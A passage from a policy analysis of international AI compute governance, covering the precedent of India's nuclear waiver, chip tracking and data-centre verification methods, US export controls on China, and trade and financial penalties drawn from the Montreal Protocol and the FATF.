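| Future power reactors | Those India chooses to call civilian | The rest |
| Tarapur reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel | During agreed periods of operation | At other times |
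| Heavy water plants | None | All, including three listed as civilian |

The plan would raise the inspected share of thermal reactor capacity from 19 to 65 per cent. Of the 14 reactors it covered, four were already under inspection and two were Russian-supplied and still under construction, so India's concession on existing plants was eight fairly small Indian reactors. In its statement to the Parliament of India (2006), the government promised that India would "not be constrained in any way in building future nuclear facilities". India also agreed that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the source of the plutonium for its 1974 test.

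The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and it entered into force the following May. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) brings a plant under inspection when India notifies the agency, "on the basis of its sole determination". It also allows India to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Squassoni noted that nobody had clarified what those measures might be, which left some doubt about whether safeguards would be permanent. India's additional protocol, in force since 2014, is much weaker than the standard version because it deals mainly with exports and gives inspectors no right to look for undeclared activity.

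The NSG then had to agree by consensus, so any of its 45 governments could block the waiver. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without a decision, as RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported. On 5 September, India repeated its non-proliferation commitments, including its moratorium on nuclear tests, and the group adopted the waiver the next day.

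The waiver, circulated by the IAEA (2008), lets suppliers sell to India's inspected civil plants although the rest of its programme remains closed to inspectors. The governments said they were acting on the basis of India's commitments and agreed to consult if any of them thought circumstances required it, but they did not make the waiver lapse if India tested another weapon. American law does require exports to stop after a test, though the president can seek to waive this requirement. Squassoni pointed out that an Indian test would therefore shut out American companies and leave their foreign competitors free to continue.

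### What India gained, and why Pakistan did not

*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the waiver as the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The practical benefit was uranium, which India bought from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and later Canada. Its reactors ran at about 50 per cent of capacity in 2008–09 and about 80 per cent four years later. American companies have gained much less, and have not completed a reactor in India since the waiver.

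India still lacks some of a member's privileges. In 2011 the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Dawn reported that the change might irritate India so soon after the waiver. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China has opposed its entry. The suppliers therefore accept India only for trade with particular plants.

Pakistan asked for a similar deal and Bush turned it down, saying in Islamabad in March 2006 that Pakistan and India were "different countries with different needs and different histories". The obvious difference was that Khan's network had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It also mattered that India offered a large market and a partner against China. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that some NSG governments wanted India as a member partly for reasons unrelated to nuclear trade controls.

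Later attempts to write general rules have still shown this preference. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the NSG, drafted criteria for admitting states outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, said the criteria would let India in and leave Pakistan out, according to Oneindia's *NSG*. Pakistan has meanwhile bought power reactors from China, so a single supplier has given it much of what India needed a worldwide exemption to get. China argued that an agreement made before it joined the NSG covered the sales.

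### Did the waiver reward defiance?

Critics thought the suppliers had given away one of the main benefits of joining the NPT, because India could now keep its nuclear weapons and still receive trade similar to that of states that had renounced them. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a "serious blow" to the non-proliferation regime and blamed heavy pressure from the Bush administration. Imported fuel for civil reactors could also free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The Arms Control Association predicted that Pakistan would respond in kind.

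Supporters replied that 34 years of refusing nuclear trade had not disarmed India or got inspectors into the reactors it had built itself. The waiver opened eight of those reactors to inspection and aligned India's export rules with those of other suppliers. Biswas, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that NPT membership is a poor indicator of commitment to non-proliferation, and North Korea's record as a member supports him.

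India accepted extra inspections, but only of what it chose to place under safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India had stayed in peaceful use, whereas for Morocco it could conclude this about all nuclear material in the country. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson found that India's plan had left some civilian plants outside safeguards, creating a third category between civil and military. They warned that some civil plants might add to India's stock of material for weapons, even when operating within the safeguards agreement.

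The effect on the arms race is harder to judge. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2009 and about 180 at the start of 2025. Pakistan's grew from about 60 to about 170 without a waiver. India might therefore have expanded at much the same rate without one, though part of Pakistan's growth may have been the response that critics feared.

The waiver probably encourages other would-be outsiders less than the critics suggested. India waited more than three decades for its exemption and got it because the United States badly wanted its friendship. Few governments could plan on waiting that long or on such strong American interest. The suppliers' more serious mistake was to give up their leverage without setting a penalty for another Indian nuclear test.

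### What kept the programmes going

Each programme had a patron, a domestic supply base or a government willing to accept isolation, and usually more than one of these. Israel had French technology and later American tolerance. India and South Africa could make most of what they needed, slowly and at some cost. Pakistan had help from China, and the United States enforced sanctions only when it did not need Pakistan's cooperation. North Korea accepted extreme isolation, but it also had its own uranium, and its neighbour China limited the pressure on it.

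These countries all succeeded, but others did not. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for defence and nuclear supplies, and both abandoned weapons efforts under American pressure. Libya had money, and centrifuges from Khan's network, but few engineers able to use them, and it gave up in December 2003. Dependence on a supplier that objects seems to have stopped programmes more reliably than general condemnation did. This suggests that a state relying on American chips for AI would be closer to Taiwan's position than to India's.

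The record is a weaker guide to a leading power, because none of the five states was as strong as the governments running the regime. France and China are closer examples, since both stayed outside the NPT until 1992 and nobody seriously tried to force them in.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Governments ran all five weapons programmes, and the Indian state owned the reactors that Singh promised to open. An American president who made a similar promise about data centres would be making it on behalf of private companies, and would need the legal power to enforce it. Companies also need customers, so they could not operate in isolation as North Korea does. Khan's network is the nearest nuclear equivalent of a stateless developer, but it depended on Pakistan's programme for technology and on governments as buyers.

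Nuclear inspectors work largely by accounting for material. India's agreement allows it to exempt no more than a kilogram of plutonium and similar material in total. Such a small limit makes sense because material taken from one place is missing there. Copying an AI model leaves the original intact, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. Even with Khan's stolen designs, Pakistan needed years to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, whereas a thief with suitable chips could run a stolen model the same day. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium than models are, and Scher and colleagues base their proposed checks on chips.

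Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear programmes. India complained that its weapons work had grown out of its power programme and that the two were difficult to separate, but it could still list each reactor as civil or military. A data centre can switch from medical research to military planning without physical changes, and the same model may be used for both.

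Exclusion could also do more economic damage with AI than it did with nuclear power. India could manage without foreign reactors because nuclear power supplied 2.8 per cent of its electricity in 2006, whereas losing access to advanced AI could affect most of an economy. Suppliers therefore have more leverage over a country that imports its chips, but they would lose more sales by using it and face more pressure to grant exceptions.

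The time scale may be the most damaging difference. Just over three years passed between the joint statement and the NSG waiver. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the requirement would fall about thirtyfold during a negotiation of that length. A compute limit agreed at the start could then be nearly useless by the end.

Withdrawal would raise the same problem. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred days. A state that secretly began it on the day it gave three months' notice, the period in the NPT, would have almost finished by the time it could legally train. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an AI agreement, based on the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. He wants members to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up, but a short notice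 period would also help a member that wanted to break out.

A bomb also keeps its value much longer than a model. North Korea needs only a modest number of working warheads to deter an attack, even if American weapons are far more advanced. An AI developer that gave up foreign chips to escape oversight would have a model that leading developers might surpass within months, so isolation is a poor strategy for anyone trying to stay at the frontier. It could still suit an actor that wanted only one capability, such as designing a biological weapon.

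## Detecting outsiders and verifying members

Inspectors discovered within months that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, because it had let them in to take samples. Israel never opened Dimona to the IAEA, and the public first saw inside its weapons plant in 1986, when a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave his photographs to a British newspaper. An international AI body would likewise have to look for AI development in states that gave it no access, and verify that its own members were keeping to the rules.

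### Finding a developer that does not cooperate

A leading power that openly stayed outside international oversight would be easy to find, since its companies advertise their models and its largest data centres are visible from space. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that locating a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it, and that checks on public products miss anything a company keeps to itself. A state or firm that hid its data centres would be harder to detect.

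Chips are usually easier to track than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips because several sites can train a model together, while only a few companies make the hardware. Sales records already show who owns many of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips were all as fast as an H100, they could do seven training runs the size of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example at once.

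The records miss much of the chip smuggling to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted there by the end of 2025, a little under half of its median estimate of the true total and less than a fifth of its highest estimate.

The evidence also arrives late. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at the price used earlier.

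Satellites and electricity records work well for detecting large sites but badly for small ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the compute each site could supply in 100 days, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Sites with similar power use | Training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres of this size or larger, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
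| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the closest thing to a published detection rate for satellites, a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is very small, and the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests largely on it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test covered only buildings that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

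A site of 10,000 H100s would need about four years for the example run, but it could train a model like Llama 3.1 in under four months. Electricity records could help find such a site, because a data centre draws a high, steady load. However, the utility would have to hand them over, and an uncooperative government would probably forbid that.

People may be the best source when a site is well hidden. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, before it began operating. A frontier AI project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk to a foreign intelligence service or a journalist, though a smaller project has fewer of them. Nobody has published a credible probability that intelligence would find a secret AI programme, or an estimate of how long it would take.

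The most optimistic estimate is that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It comes from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It assumes that both governments agree to the search and can use the manufacturers' customer records, so it is of little use for judging a state that refuses to take part. Even if both governments cooperated, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would not be found.

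### What members would have to prove

A cooperating state would start by declaring its large computing clusters and what it used them for. Baker and colleagues, whose paper concerns activities that use thousands of chips for months, divide the checking into four questions:

1. Did the declared training or other work take place as described?
2. Do the declared models, data and code meet the rules?
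3. Did the declared clusters do any large-scale work that the state left out?
4. Does the state have other large clusters that it has not declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors were worst at answering. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would therefore achieve little if a state could easily hide another. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own.

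| Layer | Evidence | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in chips | The chip's signed record of its work | Approved software on every chip, and inspections for tampering | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably break them |
| 2. Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices on the cables inside a data centre | Needs development |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Sensors in the data centre, and a secure cluster for repeating some of the work | Experiments in 2026 |
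| 4. Whistleblower programmes | What employees report | A protected channel to staff | Ready to set up |
| 5. Interviews | What employees say when asked | The right to question staff | Ready to set up |
| 6. National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and so on | None from the state under scrutiny | In use for other purposes |

### How the technical layers work

The on-chip layer depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Approved software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both examined, without showing each other the data. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing its parameters.

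Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but verifying a company that volunteers is much easier than verifying a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break the current versions. China would also have little reason to trust a log from an American-designed chip. Some older chips might need replacing.

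Response times could also help to verify where chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Europe to East Asia, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere.

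Network taps monitor from outside the chip. They copy the data that chips send one another, and a secure computer checks whether it matches the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing equipment, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead, which would leave far fewer devices to install and inspect.

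Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would do more than a simple tap. A secure processor beside each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it can connect to. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

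The sensor layer relies on comparing the work a developer declares with the work its data centre did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared workloads on a secure cluster to see whether they get the same results, and use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computation. If the declared workloads account for all of it, the data centre had no capacity left for a large secret run.

Power readings can also indicate what kind of work chips are doing. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same step together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that detects this rhythm when training is hidden among declared inference (running finished models). The best attempt to evade detection was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, and needed 93 per cent more compute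 to reach the same result.

This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected, since they thought a determined state could make it hard to classify workloads from power use. A frontier run lasts about a hundred days, so the chance of escaping notice for the whole run should be lower than one in seven, unless a disguise that works on the first day keeps working. The result applies to chips training in step with one another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses finer measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Tests like these are still far from a trial in a working data centre controlled by a hostile government.

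### Evidence from people

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering need much less engineering. A member would give employees a private way to report violations to the verifier, with protection from their employer and, if necessary, from their own government. Interviewers could question staff separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

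These methods work best when many people know about a violation and some of them disapprove. A small, loyal team could evade them. Intelligence agencies also rarely show other countries their sources. Much of the intelligence on Iraq's alleged banned weapons that the United States presented to the Security Council in February 2003 proved wrong. One rival's intelligence would probably not persuade the other members of an AI treaty.

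### What inspectors could do now

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes physical inspection as ready for use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level of their four-level scale for AI audits infeasible at present. That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

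Some visits could be remote. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections, including walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. Exporters could use them to check that restricted chips are still where the buyer said they would be, and governments would learn whether the methods might support a wider agreement.

Inspectors who visit a site can establish where chips are but learn little about what they compute. Limiting bandwidth is a fairly simple way to narrow what the chips could be doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A long written answer takes up a few kilobytes, while a full training update for a model of Llama 3.1's size takes up about 800 gigabytes. The chips could therefore serve customers but not efficiently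 join a larger training run. Training methods that exchange less data weaken this limit, so it would need regular revision.

If inspectors cannot establish what a data centre is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a last resort, cutting its power and checking that it stays off. A complete halt is therefore much easier to verify than a rule that permits only some uses. It would also cost the member far more, because the member could no longer earn anything from its chips.

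Most of the subtler tools still need years of work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A is one to two years away. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave a similar estimate for their quickest FlexHEG design. These estimates depend on someone paying for the work, and no government has yet committed to a treaty that would need these tools.

### Could inspections leak secrets?

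Inspections could expose a developer's model weights and training methods, which are worth billions of dollars and which a rival could use immediately. Governments would also worry that inspectors might learn about military projects. This objection is strong because the verification methods that are ready now require the most access, and those that would protect secrets are the least developed.

The main technical approach is to let a lot of information into a secure computer and very little out. If an inspector's test returns only a pass or a fail, it reveals one bit of information. The weights of Llama 3.1 come to about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual precision, so nobody could steal the model through test results. The developer might still cheat if it could see the questions in advance, but if they were kept secret, it might fear that they had a hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest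 that both sides approve a program that limits what the questions can extract.

Nuclear negotiators have tried something similar. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure material from a weapon and show inspectors only a red or green light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Both sides must trust the equipment, but each suspects that the other has altered it.

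Other safeguards limit what inspectors may take away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI system screen a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only findings that bear on compliance. Inspectors would have to confirm that the screening happened every time and that nobody had manipulated the AI. Data centre locations are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

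These replies are good enough for modest checks, such as counting chips or measuring electricity use, but not yet for routine tests of a rival's best model. A leading country would be right to refuse those tests until the equipment had survived serious attempts to break it.

### Could smaller training runs escape?

The other common objection is that a limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Within three years, the example run could need fewer H100s than satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other parts of a regime. Tracking new chips would work for longer, because a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied. Monitoring of declared chips would also keep working, although a lower limit would cover more owners and cost more.

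Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can maintain a fixed limit forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced developers, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production would slow the spread, and limits on research into better algorithms might too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes placing full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to do such research, which would make the problem of protecting secrets worse.

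Plan A treats falling training costs as a deadline. Astral Codex Ten argues that if university-grade hardware could train a dangerous model, anyone might be hiding a few suitable computers, and rivals could no longer rely on a deal. Plan A therefore calls for the agreement to achieve its purpose within a couple of decades at most. This is a convincing answer for a regime meant to manage the frontier for several years, but it does not help one meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands permanently.

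### After inspectors find a violation

Verification gives members evidence, but they must decide what to do with it. The IAEA, for example, can report a state to the Security Council but cannot close a reactor. North Korea tested a weapon long after IAEA inspectors had detected its violations.

An AI body would have much less time. If it discovered a hundred-day training run on the tenth day, its members would have ninety days to act. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, from asking for an explanation to closer inspection, a temporary pause and partial penalties. A government that wanted to finish its run could appear cooperative while answering each request slowly.

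Members would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misled the cloud provider. Baker and colleagues propose requiring providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Failure to report would then suggest that the provider or government was involved.

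Some hardware could stop a violation directly. A chip might need a new digital licence every few weeks and stop working without one, or a FlexHEG might block it from connecting to a large cluster. Whoever controlled the licences would have great power over other countries' computers, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Even a reliable lock would not affect chips that an outsider bought before manufacturers began installing it.

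## Economic pressure on outsiders

If inspectors found a developer outside the regime, members could refuse to sell it the inputs it needs, refuse to buy its products, or cut it off from foreign banks and investors. Denying inputs can limit even a determined government, because it cannot train a large model without chips. Closing markets or banks only causes economic losses, so a government willing to accept them can continue.

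The United States has denied inputs to Chinese AI developers since 2022. No one has yet closed markets or banks to a country for refusing AI oversight, so the best evidence on those methods comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer and stop money laundering.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the policy by allowing sales of the H200. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test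 the chips, which were subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but in July a senior Commerce Department official called H200 exports so far "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were low partly because China itself limited imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August and said most of each company's allowance would stay outside the mainland.

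About 600,000 H200s were later held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is enough for four simultaneous runs of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to fewer than 80,000 H200s at the price used earlier. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stockpile elsewhere or the sources overstated it.

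Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, a common way round the controls. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that gives companies from China, or from about twenty other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. In a hundred days, that many chips could do about half a per cent of the example run.

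The rule makes suppliers check who rents chips from their customers. If a data centre won't disclose this, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Splitting the work among linked sites does not avoid the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company.

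Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, although American companies there are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia responded by halting deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries, perhaps temporarily, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

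The November rule classifies buyers mostly by where they are headquartered. An AI regime could use the same mechanism but classify them by whether their home country accepts oversight.

### What the controls have cost China, and what they may have encouraged

The most visible cost to outsiders is the price of chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, according to one person cited by CNA. That was about three times the price a year earlier. If a developer could buy 145,000 chips at that price, the hardware for the example run would cost about $16 billion instead of $4.5 billion. Beijing's import limits explain some of the increase, so it can't all be attributed to American policy.

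Chinese companies have also been buying large quantities of weaker American products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. They probably would not have done so if domestic chips met their needs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later failed to train a model on Huawei hardware, which supports his claim.

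Critics of US chip controls think the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the foreign share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 to 21 per cent this year, leaving nearly 80 per cent to domestic suppliers. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings says China has made real progress on a domestic supply chain since 2022 and is more confident as a result. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington came to think controlled H200 sales might slow China's push for chip independence.

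Market share is a poor test of this claim because, if foreign chips stay out, the domestic share rises even when Chinese factories produce no more than before. Huawei's output this year is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. China had been subsidising its chip industry heavily since 2014, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own chips, though they probably brought the industry more money and some guaranteed customers.

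Both readings can be right because chip denial leaves China with less compute this decade than it would otherwise have had, but may give it a stronger chip industry in the next. Chip denial is therefore likely to be most powerful in a regime's first years. Renewed sales may not restore China's old dependence on American chips, since Beijing held back the H200 after Washington agreed to sell it.

### Pax Silica

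The United States needs partners to control the rest of the supply chain, and it is trying to organise them through Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and calls protecting them a "shared endeavor". It supports cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies but contains no common export ban or penalties.

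Participants at the Pax Silica retreat discussed what five proposed working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). When the initiative began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country (VOA, 2026). China's foreign ministry nevertheless responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groups.

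Pax Silica would need large changes before it could put pressure on countries outside an AI regime. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the declaration, although the supply chain depends on both. The group also does not ask members to accept AI oversight. When India joined in February, the official announcement praised its commitment to "pro-innovation" regulation and contrasted this with "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes", according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026).

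Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. The day after the signing, the United States announced new licence requirements for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also disrupted Israeli chip designers. The US government evidently still prefers its own controls to joint ones, even when the buyers are its partners.

### Closing markets: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its negotiators worried that producers would simply move to countries that stayed out. Article 4 deals with this by restricting trade with non-parties in several steps:

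1. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1993, they also had to ban exports of those chemicals to non-parties.
3. They drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, and banned imports of those too.
4. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible.

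Under paragraph 8, a country can avoid the bans without joining. If a non-party submits data showing that it fully complies with the control measures, and a meeting of the parties finds that it does, parties may trade with it as if it were a member. The parties made such a finding for Colombia in 1992, before it joined. The exemption made the bans easier to defend, because they penalised countries for using the chemicals rather than for staying out of the treaty.

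The economist Scott Barrett has argued that bans on trade with non-members put more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose joining would cost a country $100 million a year, and it earns $400 million a year from exports the ban would affect. The country gains by joining once members buy more than a quarter of those exports. When it joins, the remaining outsiders have fewer countries to trade with. For this to work, the Montreal Protocol needed a large group of members at the start, and it could not enter into force until countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it.

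Every UN member state has now joined. South Korea joined in 1992, partly because it feared for its exports. Taiwan could not join but kept to the limits for much the same reason. Countries also had incentives besides the trade bans. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, which mattered greatly to China and India, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. The record therefore supports combining trade bans with help for those who join more strongly than it supports bans alone.

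### Financial isolation: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but assessors examine some 200 jurisdictions against its standards, directly or through regional bodies. The FATF may put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list agree to a plan of reforms, and the FATF monitors their progress. The blacklist is for the worst cases. The FATF asks governments to make banks apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries, and sometimes to impose further restrictions.

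Banks provide most of the pressure to meet the FATF's standards, because dealing with a listed country brings extra paperwork and a risk of trouble with their own regulators. The standards are not a treaty, and the FATF cannot fine anyone. It does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but many banks make them anyway.

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after grey-listing, according to a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. The paper used data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, and machine learning to choose which economic and political variables to control for when comparing listed and unlisted countries. For an economy of $400 billion, the average fall is about $30 billion a year, nearly seven times the price of the chips for the example run. The estimate may be too high if countries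 tend to be listed during crises that would have driven investors away anyway.

Pakistan had resisted nuclear sanctions for decades, but it complied after the FATF put it on the grey list in 2018. It completed 34 required reforms and came off the list in 2022. It could tolerate changing its banking rules, but it considered its nuclear weapons essential. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for more than a decade without meeting the FATF's demands. An AI regime would probably have similarly mixed results, with many governments accepting inspection to protect their access to finance and very few giving up a programme they thought vital to their survival.

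A narrower financial measure is to restrict investment. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An AI regime could extend the ban to investors from all its members and to any developer outside its oversight. This would hurt private companies, but China's government could replace the lost investment.

The FATF decides by consensus, which protects large economies. In a 2016 evaluation, it gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the true owners of companies, but it never put the country on a list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, also without listing it.

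### Do treaties with penalties work better?

A 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which consistently succeeded. The researchers searched for quantitative studies of treaties' effects in every field of policy, found 224, and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones.

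Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty features that negotiators can choose, such as complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security.

An AI treaty would resemble a security or environmental treaty in its aims, so these results are a reason not to rely on reports and reviews alone. They are weaker evidence that adding sanctions would make such a treaty work, because the underlying studies are observational and governments tend to accept penalties where they already intend to comply. Trade treaties may also succeed mainly because each member profits from keeping them, which would not be true for a country asked to stop training its best model.

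### Software at the border

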